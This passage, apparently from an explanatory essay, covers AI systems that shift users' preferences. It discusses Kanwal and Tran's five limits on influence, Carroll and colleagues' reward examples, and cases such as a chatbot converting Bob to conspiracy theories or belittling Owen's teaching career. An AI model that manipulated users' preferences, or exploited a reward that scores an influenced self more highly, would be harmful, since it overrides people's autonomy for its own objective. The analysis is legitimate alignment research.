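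This handles Bob and Diana better than the formulas do. People hire personal trainers to push them when they are tired, but nobody asks a news feed to change their view of the world. It is less helpful for Alice, because people disagree about whether a good assistant holds you to what you asked for when you were thinking clearly or does what you say now. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the people affected settle this by agreement. That may be fairer than leaving it to a developer, but those people would still be deciding whether to obey Alice's earlier or later self. The AI systems they use may also influence what they think a good assistant is.

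### Limits on how an AI may change people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think AI systems are bound to influence what people want, so developers should govern that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They criticise ParetoUD because it would probably recommend doing nothing in most real situations. They propose that an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits:

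- Inner coherence limits how much conflict there may be between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, sense of identity and deeper values.
- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied the person may be with the course of events when they look back on it.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the AI may move the person's preferences away from a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity requires that, on average, the person's factual errors about things that shape their preferences do not increase.
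- Empowerment under uncertainty means that the less sure the AI is of what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Kanwal and Tran's proposal is a sketch, without experiments, and they don't claim that these are the only reasonable limits. Their formula for reflective endorsement uses the person's preferences at the end of the period, so the final self is again the judge. A converted Bob would easily pass that test. So would Owen, whose wants, goals and job may now fit together better than they did when he was a music teacher who envied his friends' salaries.

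Bounded influence gives the earlier self more protection. The formula measures the distance between the person's expected preferences and the baseline at each step, then adds up the distances. When a chatbot shifts someone's preferences by 0.2, the shift uses up 2 units of the allowance if it lasts ten steps and 20 if it lasts a hundred. A lasting change uses up much more of the allowance than a passing one, whether the change is a new prejudice or a new love of reading. The protection also depends on the baseline, because whoever chooses it decides which changes need a justification. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention for some purposes and a human tutor for education. They accept that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when someone's existing path involves addiction or violence.

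Epistemic integrity is the easiest of the five to defend, because both selves usually have an interest in being right about the facts. If the conspiracy theories are false, it protects Bob without anyone having to rank his two sets of preferences. It offers Owen less, because the chatbot told him that teaching was for people without ambition, which is more a slur than a factual error.

A chatbot could also keep updating what it infers about each user. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) says that this, like training on one fixed set of values, treats preferences as static, because a personalised assistant aims for whatever it currently infers the user wants. Such an assistant would have worked for Owen's music in January and for money in December, without registering that anything had happened in between. The paper extends this criticism to societies, whose values shift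 between generations or when conditions suddenly change. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could cover this too, with θ standing for a community's combined preferences.

### Whether an objective can avoid choosing a self

An objective can go wrong even when every reachable self ranks the same policy first, so that there is no need to choose between them. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person in their usual state gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Once influenced, they give 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. Both selves would rather the AI did nothing. Over three steps, though, doing nothing scores 15 by real-time reward, while influencing the person twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

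Carroll and colleagues think the AI should do what both selves agree it should do. Pettigrew's cafeteria example suggests the opposite, since the diner prefers ice cream whichever pill he takes but should still choose the menu with sorbet. If 25 represents five times as much satisfaction as 5, the influenced life may be better, whatever both selves say about the AI's actions. If satisfaction in the two states can't be measured on a common scale, the total of 45 is meaningless.

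Even if θ is part of the state of the world, the designer must still choose which θ scores each step when selves disagree. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has settled on an objective, the problem can always be rewritten as an ordinary Markov decision process with one fixed reward function, but the rewriting doesn't choose the objective. Pettigrew's weighted average shares authority among the selves, but someone has to set the weights. If Bob's converted self gets a weight of w, converting him scores −300 × (1 − w) + 300 × w over the three steps. Doing nothing scores 30 whatever w is, because the average counts only selves he would actually have, and he would never become a conspiracy theorist. Converting him therefore scores higher once w passes 55%.

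Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends and relatives whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count. They hope developers can build AI systems that make similarly acceptable trade-offs. People who help a friend can be wrong too, but they usually know the friend's history and have to face the friend afterwards.

Alice's request for fast food is difficult even if her assistant has never manipulated her. She isn't misinformed, and a limit on influence wouldn't resolve the difficulty, because nobody has influenced her. Doing nothing isn't neutral either, because not ordering the food carries out her first request.
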